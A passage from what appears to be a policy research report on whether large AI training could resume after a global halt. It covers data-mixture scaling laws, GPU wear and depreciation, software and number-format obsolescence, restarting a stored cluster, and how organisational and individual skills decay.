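where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, hᵢ the share of source i, and the other letters are constants fitted to small runs. The mixture appears only in the second term, which has the same value at every scale, so the best mixture never changes. In the joint law, A and B also depend on the mixture. Some mixtures then gain more than others from extra parameters or tokens, and the best one can move, as in the invented example.

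The team fitted both laws to language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and tested them on models with 3 and 7 billion. The average error was 1.39 per cent for the additive law and 1.30 per cent for the joint law. In a test with models trained on both text and images, mixtures from the two laws performed about equally well. The simpler additive law, with its fixed mixture, may therefore be good enough over a modest range. But an error of 1.3 per cent on a loss of 2 is 0.026, about half the gap between mixes A and B at s = 1,000. If the errors for the two mixes had opposite signs, the predictions might not show which mix was better.

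Li and colleagues' law multiplies the effects of mixture and model size:

L = C + ΣKᵢ/(qᵢ^αᵢ × M^βᵢ)

In the formula, M is the model's size and qᵢ is the share of a hidden ingredient, such as factual recall, that several sources may contain. The researchers fitted the formula to mixture-of-experts models with up to 150 million active parameters. They then used it to choose the selected text for a late stage of training a model with 1.2 billion active parameters. That model had a weighted average score of 53.2 per cent on seven benchmarks, compared with 51.4 per cent for a method that ignores model size and 52.6 per cent for an existing scaling law.

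Dai and Zheng ran the most direct test of whether the best mixture changes with scale. They fitted their theory to models with 200 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens, then calculated one mixture for that size and another for 700 million parameters and 16 billion tokens. The larger model reached a lower loss when trained on the mixture calculated for its own size. The same happened when they scaled from 122 million parameters and 10 billion tokens to 1 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens. In the second case, their mixture also matched one from the additive law, even though that law was fitted to runs as large as the target. These are good results, but the target runs used only about 7 and 25 times as much computation as the small ones.

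### The mixture that K2-Horizon's small models ranked last

The K2 Team had to forecast much further ahead. *K2-Horizon* describes three candidate mixtures built from the same sources. The figures are percentages of training tokens.

| Source | Web-heavy | Maths-heavy | Instruction-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 36.8 | 24.5 | 23.0 |
| Source code | 13.4 | 11.5 | 10.0 |
| Synthetic programming problems and solutions | 11.6 | 14.0 | 9.9 |
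| Mathematical reasoning | 12.7 | 23.9 | 20.0 |
| Instruction data | 4.1 | 8.6 | 13.1 |
| Synthetic reasoning, planning and similar texts | 16.4 | 12.5 | 19.0 |
| Languages other than English | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

For each mixture, the team trained 33 small models with 36 million to 1.5 billion parameters on 0.36 billion to 59 billion tokens. It measured their loss on several kinds of held-out text and fitted a scaling law to each kind. It then used these laws to predict the loss of models with 3.6, 7.0 and 31.2 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens.

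The second stage converted losses into scores on 13 benchmarks. The team fitted a formula for each benchmark to checkpoints from earlier experiments, which used other mixtures and models of up to 7 billion parameters. Each formula's inputs were the losses on ten sets of held-out text and the model's loss on its own answers to the benchmark's questions. This last loss takes little compute to measure and is a sign of whether the model can answer the questions correctly.

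In longer training runs at 1.5 billion parameters, the instruction-heavy mixture had the highest average score, 40.5, and led at every checkpoint the team tested. The web-heavy mixture had the lowest, 36.6. The forecast for 31.2 billion parameters reversed the order, with 57.4 for web-heavy, 56.7 for maths-heavy and 55.1 for instruction-heavy. The team followed the forecast and chose the web-heavy mixture, which was predicted to win 11 of the 13 benchmarks, with the maths-heavy one ahead on the two hardest mathematics tests.

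Nobody knows whether the forecast was right, because the team did not train the two losing mixtures at full scale. The success of the finished models doesn't show that it was, since a different mixture might have done better. The team also extrapolated to about 7,000 times as much computation, because the largest target model had about 20 times as many parameters as the biggest model in the fit and trained on about 340 times as many tokens as the longest run.

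The web-heavy mixture's predicted lead over the instruction-heavy one is 2.2 points at 3.6 billion parameters and 2.3 at 31.2 billion, so model size hardly affects it over that range. Most of the reversal must therefore come from the jump to 20 trillion tokens or from the change from measured to predicted scores. If the second stage tends to predict scores that are too high for models trained on web text, it could produce a reversal that would not appear in real models. Comparing predicted and measured scores for the 1.5-billion-parameter runs would help distinguish these explanations.

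The team also departed from its forecast in the final mixture, moving about four percentage points from web text to mathematics and other languages. The flagship started training before all the data was ready, so the team chose the flagship's second-phase mixture to make its overall proportions match those of the other models. The team thus applied a forecast made for models of up to 31.2 billion parameters to a mixture-of-experts model with 375 billion.

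The next table compares the studies by how much larger the target was than the biggest run used to make the prediction.

| Study | Largest run in the fit | Target run | Increase in computation | Other mixtures trained at the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1M parameters, 1B tokens | 1B parameters, 25B tokens | 25,000 times | Yes |
| *Olmix* | 30M, 3B | 1B, 100B | 1,100 times | Yes |
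| Shukor and colleagues | 1.4B, 46B | 7B, 150B | 16 times | Yes |
| Dai and Zheng | 122M, 10B | 1B, 30B | 25 times | Yes |
| *K2-Horizon* | 1.5B, 59B | 31.2B, 20,000B | 7,000 times | No |

RegMix made a bigger jump in scale than the K2 Team, but it went from tiny models to a small one. By the 6ND estimate, every target model compared with trained rivals took less than 10²² FLOP, whereas K2-Horizon's 31.2-billion-parameter target would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴.

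### When the best data runs out

A shortage of data can also go unnoticed in small runs. If a source has U unique tokens and makes up a share h of a run of D tokens, the model trains on each of them r = hD/U times on average. The inventory in *K2-Horizon* lists roughly 750 billion tokens of instruction data. In a run of 20 trillion tokens, the instruction-heavy mixture would go through them about 3.5 times. The longest small run needed fewer than 8 billion of those tokens, so it could not show how much harm repetition does.

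Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating an entire dataset up to about four times does little harm, and many engineers use this as a rule of thumb. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, argue that the limit is much higher when only part of the mixture repeats. In more than 2,000 runs with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters, they mixed a scarce source, such as German text or mathematical web pages, with plentiful general text. The best number of repetitions grew with the length of the run and reached 15 to 20, because the general text kept adding new material.

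Their formula gives repeated text a declining value. After r passes, the scarce source is worth

U × [1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁))]

tokens, where r₁ is a constant fitted to the runs. With an invented r₁ of 10, four passes are worth 3.6 times the original data, 20 passes are worth 9.5 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 11 times. General text that never repeats always counts in full.

How strict a quality filter should be depends on the length of the run. Sedova and colleagues compared several filters on web text. The top 5 per cent gave the best results at first, but after about 5 billion tokens the top 10 per cent overtook it, because the smaller set had become repetitive. A team that chose its filter in short tests would pick one too strict for a long run.

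The higher limit needs some caution. The researchers measured loss only on the scarce kind of text, so a team that cares more about general ability might prefer fewer repetitions. Larger models also overfitted sooner, although they still reached a lower loss than small ones. When the researchers used the smaller models to predict results for the largest, the formula explained about two-thirds of the variation for German and about three-quarters for mathematics. Even when they fitted a separate formula to each model size and used it only to predict the later part of training, the mixtures chosen with it wasted a median of 26 per cent of the training tokens compared with the best mixture found, and at least 76 per cent in the worst tenth of cases.

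### Which parts of the choice still need judgement

The search for a mixture now largely follows a set procedure. *Olmix* describes the one the Allen Institute for AI used for its Olmo 3 models, and the code is public. For m sources, the team trains at least 3(m + 1) proxy models with 30 million parameters each. It fits one curve per benchmark task, then solves for the mixture with the lowest average predicted loss, while limiting how often any source may repeat. With 24 sources, the minimum is 75 proxies, which take about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the 6ND estimate, or about 7 per cent of the compute needed to train one of the team's 1-billion-parameter test models.

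The mixture with the lowest predicted loss did not produce the best 1-billion-parameter model. To allow for errors in the predictions, the team added a penalty that pulled the answer towards the natural proportions of the data, and this produced a better model. The team also found that when a source is added or revised, as normally happens during a project, engineers can keep the proportions among the unaffected sources and recalculate only the rest. Over five such updates, this kept 95 per cent of the benefit of recalculating the whole mixture each time and needed 74 per cent fewer proxies.

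Mixtures chosen by people have not done especially well against these methods. Li and colleagues compared their formula with a mixture that people had designed and selected by trying many recipes on the full-size target model. The human-designed mixture scored 49.6 per cent, 3.6 points lower than the formula's. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary web text was most strongly linked to good results across tasks, although the developers of GPT-3 had given extra weight to Wikipedia because of its perceived quality.

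People still have to decide what the procedure should aim for, and that choice can matter a great deal. Shukor and colleagues used the same law to choose two mixtures for a 7-billion-parameter model, one to minimize the average loss on all the training sources and the other to minimize the loss on a small set of high-quality conversations. The model trained on the first mixture scored 32 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the one trained on the second scored 37. People also have to choose the limit on repetition. The Olmix experiments mostly used a limit of four, far below Sedova and colleagues' 15 to 20, and the recommended mixture changed substantially as the limit rose. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* that methods also transfer poorly between different goals and kinds of data, so a team can't simply copy another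 team's answer.

Someone also has to decide when to trust a forecast over a measurement, as the K2 Team did. Each large run tests that judgement at most once, and only weakly, because the team learns how its chosen mixture performed but not how the others would have. An engineer who has chosen the data for five flagship models may still not know whether any of those choices was the best available.

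A team could get better feedback without training a flagship twice. The predicted gap between K2-Horizon's web-heavy and instruction-heavy mixtures is almost as large at 3.6 billion parameters as at 31.2 billion. Training a 3.6-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens takes about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 13 days on 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent of their peak rate. One such run on each mixture would show whether the reversal is real at that size. Scher and colleagues' draft would allow these two runs with the inspectors' approval. The small runs behind the forecast each used too little computation to need approval, unless the draft's restrictions on research applied.

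## How quickly clusters and training software become obsolete

A team resuming large training runs after a long halt would need working hardware and software as well as skilled people. Chips wear out, become slow and expensive compared with newer ones, and lose software support. Wear depends mainly on how the owner treats the chips. The other two problems come from progress elsewhere, so a halt that applied to everyone could slow or even stop them.

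### How long accelerators last

Sayers (*The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*, 2026) puts the life of a data-centre GPU at one to three years and attributes this to constant use, heat and a lack of maintenance. Zeoli (*How Long Does a GPU Last?*, 2026) traces that figure to a single 2024 post that quoted an unnamed architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Replacement records suggest much longer lives. The operators of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, replaced only six GPUs among 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. Zeoli calculates annual replacement rates of 0.36 per cent for the A100s and 0.82 per cent for the H100s, which correspond to four A100s and two H100s. These are too few to show that the H100 is less reliable. Still, with only two H100 failures, a true rate much above 3 per cent a year is unlikely, and at a constant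 3 per cent about three-quarters of the H100s would still work after ten years.

People often quote a GPU failure rate of about 9 per cent a year instead, but that figure counts stopped jobs rather than dead chips. It comes from the 220 interruptions that Meta attributed to GPUs and their memory during 54 days of training Llama 3. After most memory errors, the GPU replaces the damaged row of memory with a spare and can be used again.

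Older fleets have also held up well. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 V100s at more than 80 per cent utilization for five and a half years, and only 0.4 per cent of them had a double-bit error, a memory fault the chip cannot correct. Alphabet says it has TPUs running at full utilization after seven or eight years. Data on older chips are scarce, and failure rates may rise with age.

A cluster needs more spare machines than the replacement rates suggest, because servers can be out of service without needing replacement. Epoch AI estimates that a million-GPU cluster could manage with 480 spare servers, about 0.4 per cent of the total, if each failed server came back within a day. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of Delta's error records, projects that large clusters would need 5 to 20 per cent extra capacity. It also finds that GPU memory went more than 30 times longer between errors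 than the rest of the GPU. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, however, memory was the leading cause of interruptions, so the parts that fail most in one cluster are a poor guide to which will fail most in another.

Cooling and circuit-board design can matter as much as age to GPU reliability. On Titan, an earlier Oak Ridge supercomputer, serious memory errors and lost connections to the server's processor led to GPU replacements, according to *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). George Ostrouchov and colleagues, who published Titan's failure records, found that reliability depended strongly on how well the machine removed heat. Oak Ridge had to rework the GPU assemblies or boards three times.

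These records all come from machines in use. A GPU without power carries no current and stays cool, so its circuits should age more slowly, but other parts of a cluster deteriorate in storage. Lead-acid backup batteries typically last three to five years. Humid or polluted air corrodes contacts, and stagnant coolant can corrode pipes or grow bacteria. Solid-state drives slowly lose the charge that holds their data. The industry standard for business drives only requires a fully worn drive to keep its data for three months without power at 40°C. A company that wanted to keep its checkpoints through a long halt would do better to copy them to tape.

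### How fast newer chips improve

Nvidia has introduced a new generation of data-centre GPU every two or three years. The table uses its published peak rates for 16-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | Announced | Trillion operations per second | Maximum power (watts) | Trillion operations per second per watt | Smallest format for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 300 | 0.42 | 16-bit |
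| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 | 16-bit |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 | 700 | 1.41 | 8-bit |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 1,000 | 2.25 | 4-bit |

Each chip was between 2.3 and 3.2 times as fast as the one before, but part of that gain came from using more electricity. Speed per watt rose by a factor of between 1.6 and 1.9. Over the whole period, speed grew by about 51 per cent a year per chip and 27 per cent a year per watt.

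When Nvidia's engineers moved DeepSeek-V3 training from H100s to GB200s and retuned the layout, each GPU did 2.8 times as much useful work. A GB200's GPUs can draw 1,200 watts each, so each GPU probably did about 1.7 times as much work per watt.

Gains per dollar are harder to measure, because owners of older chips cut their prices to keep them rented. According to Zeoli, an A100 rented for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour in September 2026. An H100 cost $2.35 an hour on a one-year contract in March and $2.75 at short notice in September. An H100 therefore offered only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much peak arithmetic per dollar as an A100, although it is more than three times as fast. Amazon reports that its Trainium3 AI chip, which began shipping in early 2026, gives 30 to 40 per cent more performance per dollar than Trainium2. Amazon rents out both chips, so it has an interest in that comparison.

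GPU rental prices can rise as well as fall. An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, and one-year contracts had dropped to $1.70 an hour by October 2025. Contract prices then rose 38 per cent in five months because demand for computing power exceeded supply.

A chip can also remain good enough for a leading run long after a faster one appears. The K2 Team trained its 2026 flagship on H200s, which have the same processor design as the 2022 H100 but more memory.

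### The dispute over accounting lives

A company depreciates its servers by spreading their cost over the years it expects to use them. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives an example in which $1 billion of servers costs $200 million a year on a five-year schedule and $167 million on a six-year one. A longer schedule raises reported profit without changing what the company paid.

| Company | Server life in latest annual report | Most recent change to server life | Disclosed effect |
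|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, five for some equipment | Some equipment cut from six years to five, January 2025 | $1.4 billion more depreciation in 2025 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Most equipment extended to 5.5 years, January 2025 | $2.9 billion less depreciation in 2025 |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | Raised from four years to six, July 2022 | $3.7 billion higher operating income in fiscal 2023 |
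| Alphabet | Generally six years | None in its latest report | None |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Raised from five years, January 2023 | $20 million lower expenses in 2023 |

Before 2025, most changes made depreciation schedules longer. Amazon lengthened its schedule from four years to five in 2022, crediting better hardware, software and data-centre designs, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. It moved to six years in 2024, then partly reversed that increase a year later because of the pace of AI development. Amazon also took a charge of about $920 million for equipment it decided to retire early, according to Cooper's *Hyperscaler depreciation* (2026).

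The 2026 changes to expected lifespans mostly affected assets other than AI servers. Microsoft extended the expected life of its data-centre and office buildings from 15 years to 25, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. Meta set the expected life of some non-AI servers at seven years, according to CTech. Alphabet kept its servers at six years, but its annual report added expected technological developments to the factors behind its estimates, according to Stocktwits' *Michael Burry Flags Wording, Methodology Updates In Google Parent Alphabet’s Fresh Filing* (2026).

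The investor Michael Burry argues that these schedules are too long and will understate the industry's depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Fortune (2026) reports a similar argument from an investment analyst named Brightman, who considers a chip obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase price, running costs and cost of capital. Brightman argues that AI hardware reaches that point well before five or six years.

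Cooper is not persuaded, arguing that companies have good reasons to replace equipment at different times. A company that sells its servers after three years should subtract the expected resale price from the cost it depreciates. Cooper adds that a company that assumes too long a useful life will have to correct it later through higher charges or a write-off. Zeoli accepts a six-year life but objects to charging the same amount each year. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought for $40,000 in 2023, including its share of the server and network, would earn about $101,000 over six years after running costs, half of it in the first two years.

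*How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) distinguishes four measures of a chip's value: what it cost, what it earns in use, what a buyer would pay for it and what equivalent computing would cost today. The distinction is useful for an idle cluster because a chip can be obsolete by the last measure and still be worth running. An A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run and rents for at least $1.02, so an owner who has already paid for it has good reason to keep it. In August 2026, CoreWeave signed an A100 contract that lasts until 2029.

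### Relative value when everyone stops

Amazon shortened its schedule because AI technology was improving faster. That reason would disappear if an agreement stopped chip production everywhere. The B200 and its contemporaries would remain among the best chips available, and each failure would leave fewer of them. Rents might still fall because nobody would be renting chips for large training runs, but the chips would be no less capable compared with anyone else's.

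If factories keep making chips for running existing models and efficiency improves by 27 per cent a year, new chips would do about eleven times as much work per watt after a decade. Few companies would pay to store the old chips, so a government that broke the agreement would probably start with newer and much faster machines.

Those machines might suit training less well. Nvidia's B300, announced in 2025, does roughly 50% more 4-bit arithmetic per second than the B200 but about the same amount of 16-bit arithmetic. That helps companies run models in 4 bits but does little for training in 16 bits. Designers who expected no large training runs could also save money on the fast links between servers. A team returning to large training runs would then have more computing power than before, but its old layouts might be useless.

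If a country outside the agreement kept training, the idle chips would lose value in the ordinary way.

### Chips and code that drop out of support

A training program depends on several layers of software. A framework such as PyTorch turns the model's code into calls to libraries of fast GPU routines. CUDA, Nvidia's programming toolkit, compiles those routines for particular chips, and a driver passes the work from the operating system to the GPU. Each layer supports only certain versions of the others.

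CUDA 13.0 dropped support for Volta, the V100's generation, in August 2025, eight years after the chip came out. V100s still work with CUDA 12 and a driver from that period, but their owners can't use libraries that need the newer toolkit. If the H100 is supported for the same length of time, it would lose support around 2030. Cloud companies have retired old chips at a similar age. Microsoft's Azure stopped offering V100s in September 2025, though Zeoli notes that the chips still worked.

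Individual libraries can exclude an older chip sooner. FlashAttention-2, released in 2023, required an A100 or newer, so it never supported the V100. Code can also fail to run on a new chip because it depends on features specific to an old one. FlashAttention-3 relies on H100 instructions that Nvidia removed from the B200, so its developers had to write another version for the newer chip.

Changes to training frameworks also make old code obsolete. Google's TensorFlow 2, released in 2019, broke many programs written for TensorFlow 1. PyTorch has replaced its original system for fully sharded training with a second version that stores the model's parts differently, so old code needs changes. Since January 2025, PyTorch has also rejected some kinds of stored data in checkpoints by default, to keep malicious files from running code. A harmless old checkpoint may therefore fail to load, though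 an engineer who recognizes the error message can fix this in a minute by changing one setting.

### From 16-bit to 4-bit training

Switching to smaller number formats is a bigger change, because it affects how the model trains as well as whether the program runs. The B200's peak rate doubles from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and doubles again at 4 bits. A team that still trains entirely in BF16 can use at most a quarter of the chip's top speed.

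DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the large multiplications in training V3, which it released in December 2024. In 2025 Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, doing most of the multiplications in 4 bits, and got almost the same results as with 8 bits. That run took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND estimate, far less than a leading run.

A 4-bit number in Nvidia's format can have only eight sizes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. To cover a wider range, each group of 16 neighbouring numbers shares a scale, and the chip divides each number by that scale before rounding it to one of these sizes. Suppose the largest number in a group is 0.3 and the scale is 0.05. The chip stores 0.3 as 6 and 0.05 as 1, but 0.012 becomes 0.24, which the chip rounds to 0.

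If small gradients were rounded to zero at every step, the model would never learn from them. Nvidia's researchers therefore rounded gradients up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely in proportion to its closeness. The value 0.24 becomes 0.5 in 48 per cent of cases and 0 otherwise, so the average stays at 0.24. They also kept some layers in a larger number format and mixed the values within each group so that one extreme number could not set the scale for the whole group.

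An engineer whose experience ended with BF16 would have to learn these methods and the failures they prevent. The team could avoid that by continuing to train in BF16, but the run would take longer. That might be a sensible choice for a team's first attempt after a halt.

### Running a training program from two years ago

A program from December 2024 that used PyTorch 2.5 and CUDA 12.4 on H100s should still run on the same chips. Nvidia designs new drivers to work with programs built using older toolkits, and engineers can store a program with all its libraries in a container. The container does not include the driver or the operating system kernel, so the team has to keep the old versions of those or confirm that current ones work. It should also keep its own copy of every library, because download sites sometimes remove old releases.

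On B200s, the same container would fail. PyTorch's standard builds had no code for that chip until version 2.7, in April 2025. The team would have to upgrade PyTorch and CUDA, recompile any custom routines, replace FlashAttention-3 and retune the layout. It would then have to check that the new version still trained the model properly by comparing loss curves and deciding whether the differences mattered. The results would not match the old ones bit for bit, because the new routines add numbers in a different order.

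Most of this is ordinary software work that a team can do on one or two servers. AI coding agents could probably do much of it, since they can check the new program against the old one. The final test of the network and the layout still needs the full cluster.

Old software keeps working when nothing around it changes. If no new chips were made during a halt, a system on an isolated network with no software updates could stay usable for as long as its hardware lasted. If chip production continued, companies would maintain the software their customers used. Running a model needs only the forward pass, so the code for gradients, optimizers and sharded checkpoints would get less testing and could stop working without anyone noticing.

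### Better algorithms make old recipes obsolete

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. It puts scores from many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models from different years. The estimated decline is much faster than the threefold annual decline that Scher and colleagues cite. Over three years, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 216 at the sixfold rate and 27 at the threefold rate.

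Algorithmic progress makes a team's training recipe obsolete, but it makes an old cluster more useful, because an H100 can run most new algorithms and needs less computation to reach a given result. A cluster in storage still falls further behind newer hardware each year.

A halt would slow this process. Researchers could no longer test ideas in large runs, and the benefits of some of the most valuable improvements may appear only at that scale, as Davidson argues. Some recent progress has also come from training models on text written by stronger ones, and a halt would stop the supply of stronger models. Scher and colleagues' draft would also restrict the research itself.

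Much research needs little computation, and the draft would leave training runs below 10²² FLOP without oversight. Existing models could still propose ideas, write code and improve training data. Governments would find it harder to detect a better algorithm than a large cluster. If the yearly efficiency gain fell from sixfold to 2.4-fold, half the pace on a logarithmic scale, the computation needed would still fall by a factor of about 14 in three years.

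### A cluster switched off for three years

Suppose a company switches off 100,000 H100s in December 2026 and turns them back on in December 2029, while the rest of the world carries on as before. The cluster has 12,500 servers with eight GPUs each. Assume that stored GPUs fail as often as GPUs in use on Delta, which is probably pessimistic.

Between 97.6 and 98.9 per cent of the GPUs would still work. The software would too, if the company had stored the driver, operating system, libraries and training code together, because none of them would have changed.

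The 1,100 to 2,400 dead GPUs would be spread across 8 to 18 per cent of the servers. Technicians could move working GPUs out of the worst servers to complete the others, which would leave at least 12,190 full servers. Fifty technicians each replacing four GPUs a day would finish in at most 12 working days. They would also have to replace batteries, flush the cooling system and restore data from tape. The security certificates that servers use to verify one another's identity would probably have expired, and engineers would have to renew them before the servers could communicate.

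The team would then have to find the servers that start up but don't work reliably. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) describes how Meta did this on two clusters with 24,000 A100s in total. Programs checked every server every five minutes for faults such as memory errors, broken links and missing storage. Meta immediately took any server with a serious fault out of service, and aimed to prevent any bad server from causing a second failure. If even one server in a thousand had a hidden fault, a job on the whole cluster would include about 12 faulty servers.

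An old cluster can become uncompetitive but remain usable. It would still complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days, as it would have in 2026. If chips kept improving at their recent rate, a rival with 100,000 new chips would finish in about eight and a half days and use half as much electricity. A cloud company might scrap the old cluster for that reason. A government trying to break out of an agreement would care much less, because at $0.40 per GPU-hour the 29-day run would cost only about $28 million to operate.

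The stored training recipe would be much further behind than the chips. At sixfold yearly progress, a rival would need only about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP to match the old recipe's results with 10²⁶ FLOP. But if the new methods were public and worked on H100s, the old cluster could perform that much computation in a little over three hours.

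## Which skills would decay fastest without large runs

Nobody appears to have measured how quickly engineers lose the skill of training very large models. There has been little opportunity, because no leading company has paused its large training runs for years and then resumed them. Any ranking of these skills by how fast they would fade must therefore be inferred from factories that slowed or stopped production, tests of people who went months without practice, and what each skill involves.

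### Forgetful people and lost routines

An organization can lose an ability even if none of its engineers forgets anything. Suppose one engineer knows which of a cluster's alarms are usually false, another knows whom to call at the network switch supplier, and a third maintains the program that relaunches the job. Together they can restart a failed run in ten minutes. If large runs halt and the three move to different teams, each knows as much as before, but no team can restart a run that quickly. Conversely, all three may forget the details of a procedure, but the organization can still carry it out if software performs it.

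*On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* uses records from ambulance companies to separate the effect of staff leaving from that of the remaining staff losing their skills. Departures contributed about twice as much to forgetting as skill loss did.

A halt could lead to serious staff losses, because specialists in large runs would have little to do. If 15 per cent of a ten-person team left each year (an invented rate), eight or nine people would remain after one year and four or five after five. At 30 per cent, seven would remain after one year and fewer than two after five. A government that broke an agreement could try to recall the people who had left, and under Scher and colleagues' proposals governments would already be tracking AI researchers. But the recalled engineers would have learned different tools at different companies, and many would never have worked together.

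### How fast factories forget

Economists usually describe an organization's forgetting with the formula

K(t+1) = rK(t) + q(t)

where K(t) is the firm's usable experience at the start of month t, q(t) is the experience it gains that month, usually counted in units built, and r is the share of old experience that survives the month. If production stops, q is zero, and after n months the firm keeps rⁿ of what it had. Researchers can't observe K directly. They look for the value of r that best explains how the labour or cost of each unit changed as output rose and fell.

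Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple applied this method to the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, during the Second World War. In 1990 they estimated that a yard kept only about 75 per cent of its experience from one month to the next. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records from the US National Archives and found much less forgetting, possibly none. César Hidalgo, in the Financial Times' *How economies forget*, gives Thompson's range as 3 to 6 per cent a month. Hidalgo converts this to a loss of roughly 40 to 50 per cent a year, but the monthly rates compound to 31 to 52 per cent.

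Lanier Benkard studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 airliner and estimated in 2000 that the company kept 61 per cent of its experience over a year, or about 96 per cent a month.

| Estimate | Kept each month | Left after one year | Left after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipyards, Argote and colleagues | 75% | 3.2% | 0.003% |
| Shipyards, Thompson, 6% monthly loss | 94% | 48% | 11% |
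| Aircraft, Benkard | 96% | 61% | 23% |
| Shipyards, Thompson, 3% monthly loss | 97% | 69% | 33% |
| Shipyards, Thompson, no loss | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In many factories, each doubling of experience cuts the work per unit by about 20 per cent, so losing half of that experience raises it by about 25 per cent. On that assumption, a one-year stop at Benkard's rate would raise the work per unit by 17 per cent, and a three-year stop would raise it by 61 per cent. At Argote and colleagues' rate, the work would triple after one year and rise 28-fold after three. The 28-fold figure can't be right, because new yards needed far less work than that to build their first ships.

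The estimates differ so much partly because anything that raises costs after a slowdown can look like forgetting. If a shipyard switches to a more complicated ship, each ship takes longer to build even if the workers remember everything. Thompson's data were detailed enough to account for such changes. Lockheed's costs are similarly hard to interpret. An L-1011 cost $20 million to build in 1975 and $29 million in 1982, although experience should have made it cheaper. Benkard attributed the increase to forgetting, in a plant with few orders and a changing workforce.

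Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski offered a simpler explanation. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes their model of aircraft production, which included strikes, parts shortages, and grounded aircraft whose owners wanted parts from unfinished planes. The model closely matched the costs of another airliner, the MD-80, without any organizational forgetting. They also examined production before and after strikes and found that costs at both companies rose slightly, then quickly returned to normal.

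That is good evidence against rapid forgetting during a short stop. But supervisors and managers worked on the production line during the strikes, so part of the organization stayed in practice. During a halt on large training runs, nobody would be practicing these skills, and the halt could last much longer than a strike. The researchers also lacked Lockheed's data on parts shortages and had to use a substitute.

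Knowledge may last longer in office work than in factory work. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* followed an architectural engineering firm for seven years and found virtually no loss of knowledge. The firm's staff did design work, which is closer to an AI engineer's job than factory work is. In contrast, *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* examined 2,732 attempts to improve quality at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer and found that forgetting eroded the gains.

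All these firms kept working for most of the period studied, so applying their rates to a stop of several years means extrapolating. One year of data can't show whether all of a firm's know-how fades or only part of it. Suppose that 60 per cent of a firm's know-how is in its software and documents and never fades, while the other 40 per cent fades at Argote and colleagues' rate. After a year, 61 per cent remains, the same as in Benkard's estimate. After three years, the firm still has 60 per cent, but at Benkard's rate it would have 23 per cent. How much of an AI training skill would survive a long stop therefore depends heavily on how much of it is in software.

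The formula also implies that a firm that forgets quickly can recover quickly. At constant output, experience levels off when each month's losses equal its gains. That ceiling is four months' worth of output if r is 0.75 and 25 months' worth if r is 0.96. After a one-year stop, the first firm would take eight months of normal production to return to 90 per cent of its ceiling. The second would take 33 months, even though it had lost a smaller share of its experience. A government trying to train a model quickly would care about the recovery time as much as the loss.

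### How fast individuals forget

Psychologists have much more data on individuals, though mostly on manual skills. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the most recent large review, combines 1,344 measurements from 457 reports on skills that involve physical movement. Without practice, people lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months if the test measured accuracy, 13 months if it measured speed, and 11 months if it measured both. In an earlier version of the analysis, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, Tatel (2023) estimated that people lost the whole gain in one to two and a half years.

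These estimates assume that people lose the same amount every month, whereas the factory formula assumes that they lose the same share of what remains. If someone has lost half the gain after 6.5 months, about 8 per cent of it is left after a year under the first assumption and 28 per cent under the second. The difference is large over a long halt, and few experiments last long enough to show which assumption is right.

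In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 measurements of skill decay and found that people lost cognitive skills faster than physical ones, and accuracy faster than speed. After more than a year without practice, performance had dropped by 1.4 standard deviations on average. A typical trainee then did about as well as someone at the 8th percentile had done at the end of training.

A closer comparison with repairing a large training run is a complex medical procedure that doctors rarely practise. *Low Frequency, High Complexity* tested emergency doctors on a heart scan done with a probe in the patient's throat during cardiac arrest. Their proficiency fell by more than 30 per cent after six months without retraining or clinical use. The doctors had trained on a simulator, so it is unclear whether the same loss would occur with real patients.

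*Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* reports more encouraging results. Beginners who returned after a year had kept an estimated 76 per cent of their gain in speed and 68 per cent of their reduction in errors. They dropped the needle and thread more often, but did not make more unnecessary punctures in the practice tube. The estimate for errors is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 25 to 92 per cent. Even so, the average from the 2025 review would have predicted a much larger loss of accuracy, which suggests that an average over many tasks poorly predicts the loss in any one of them.

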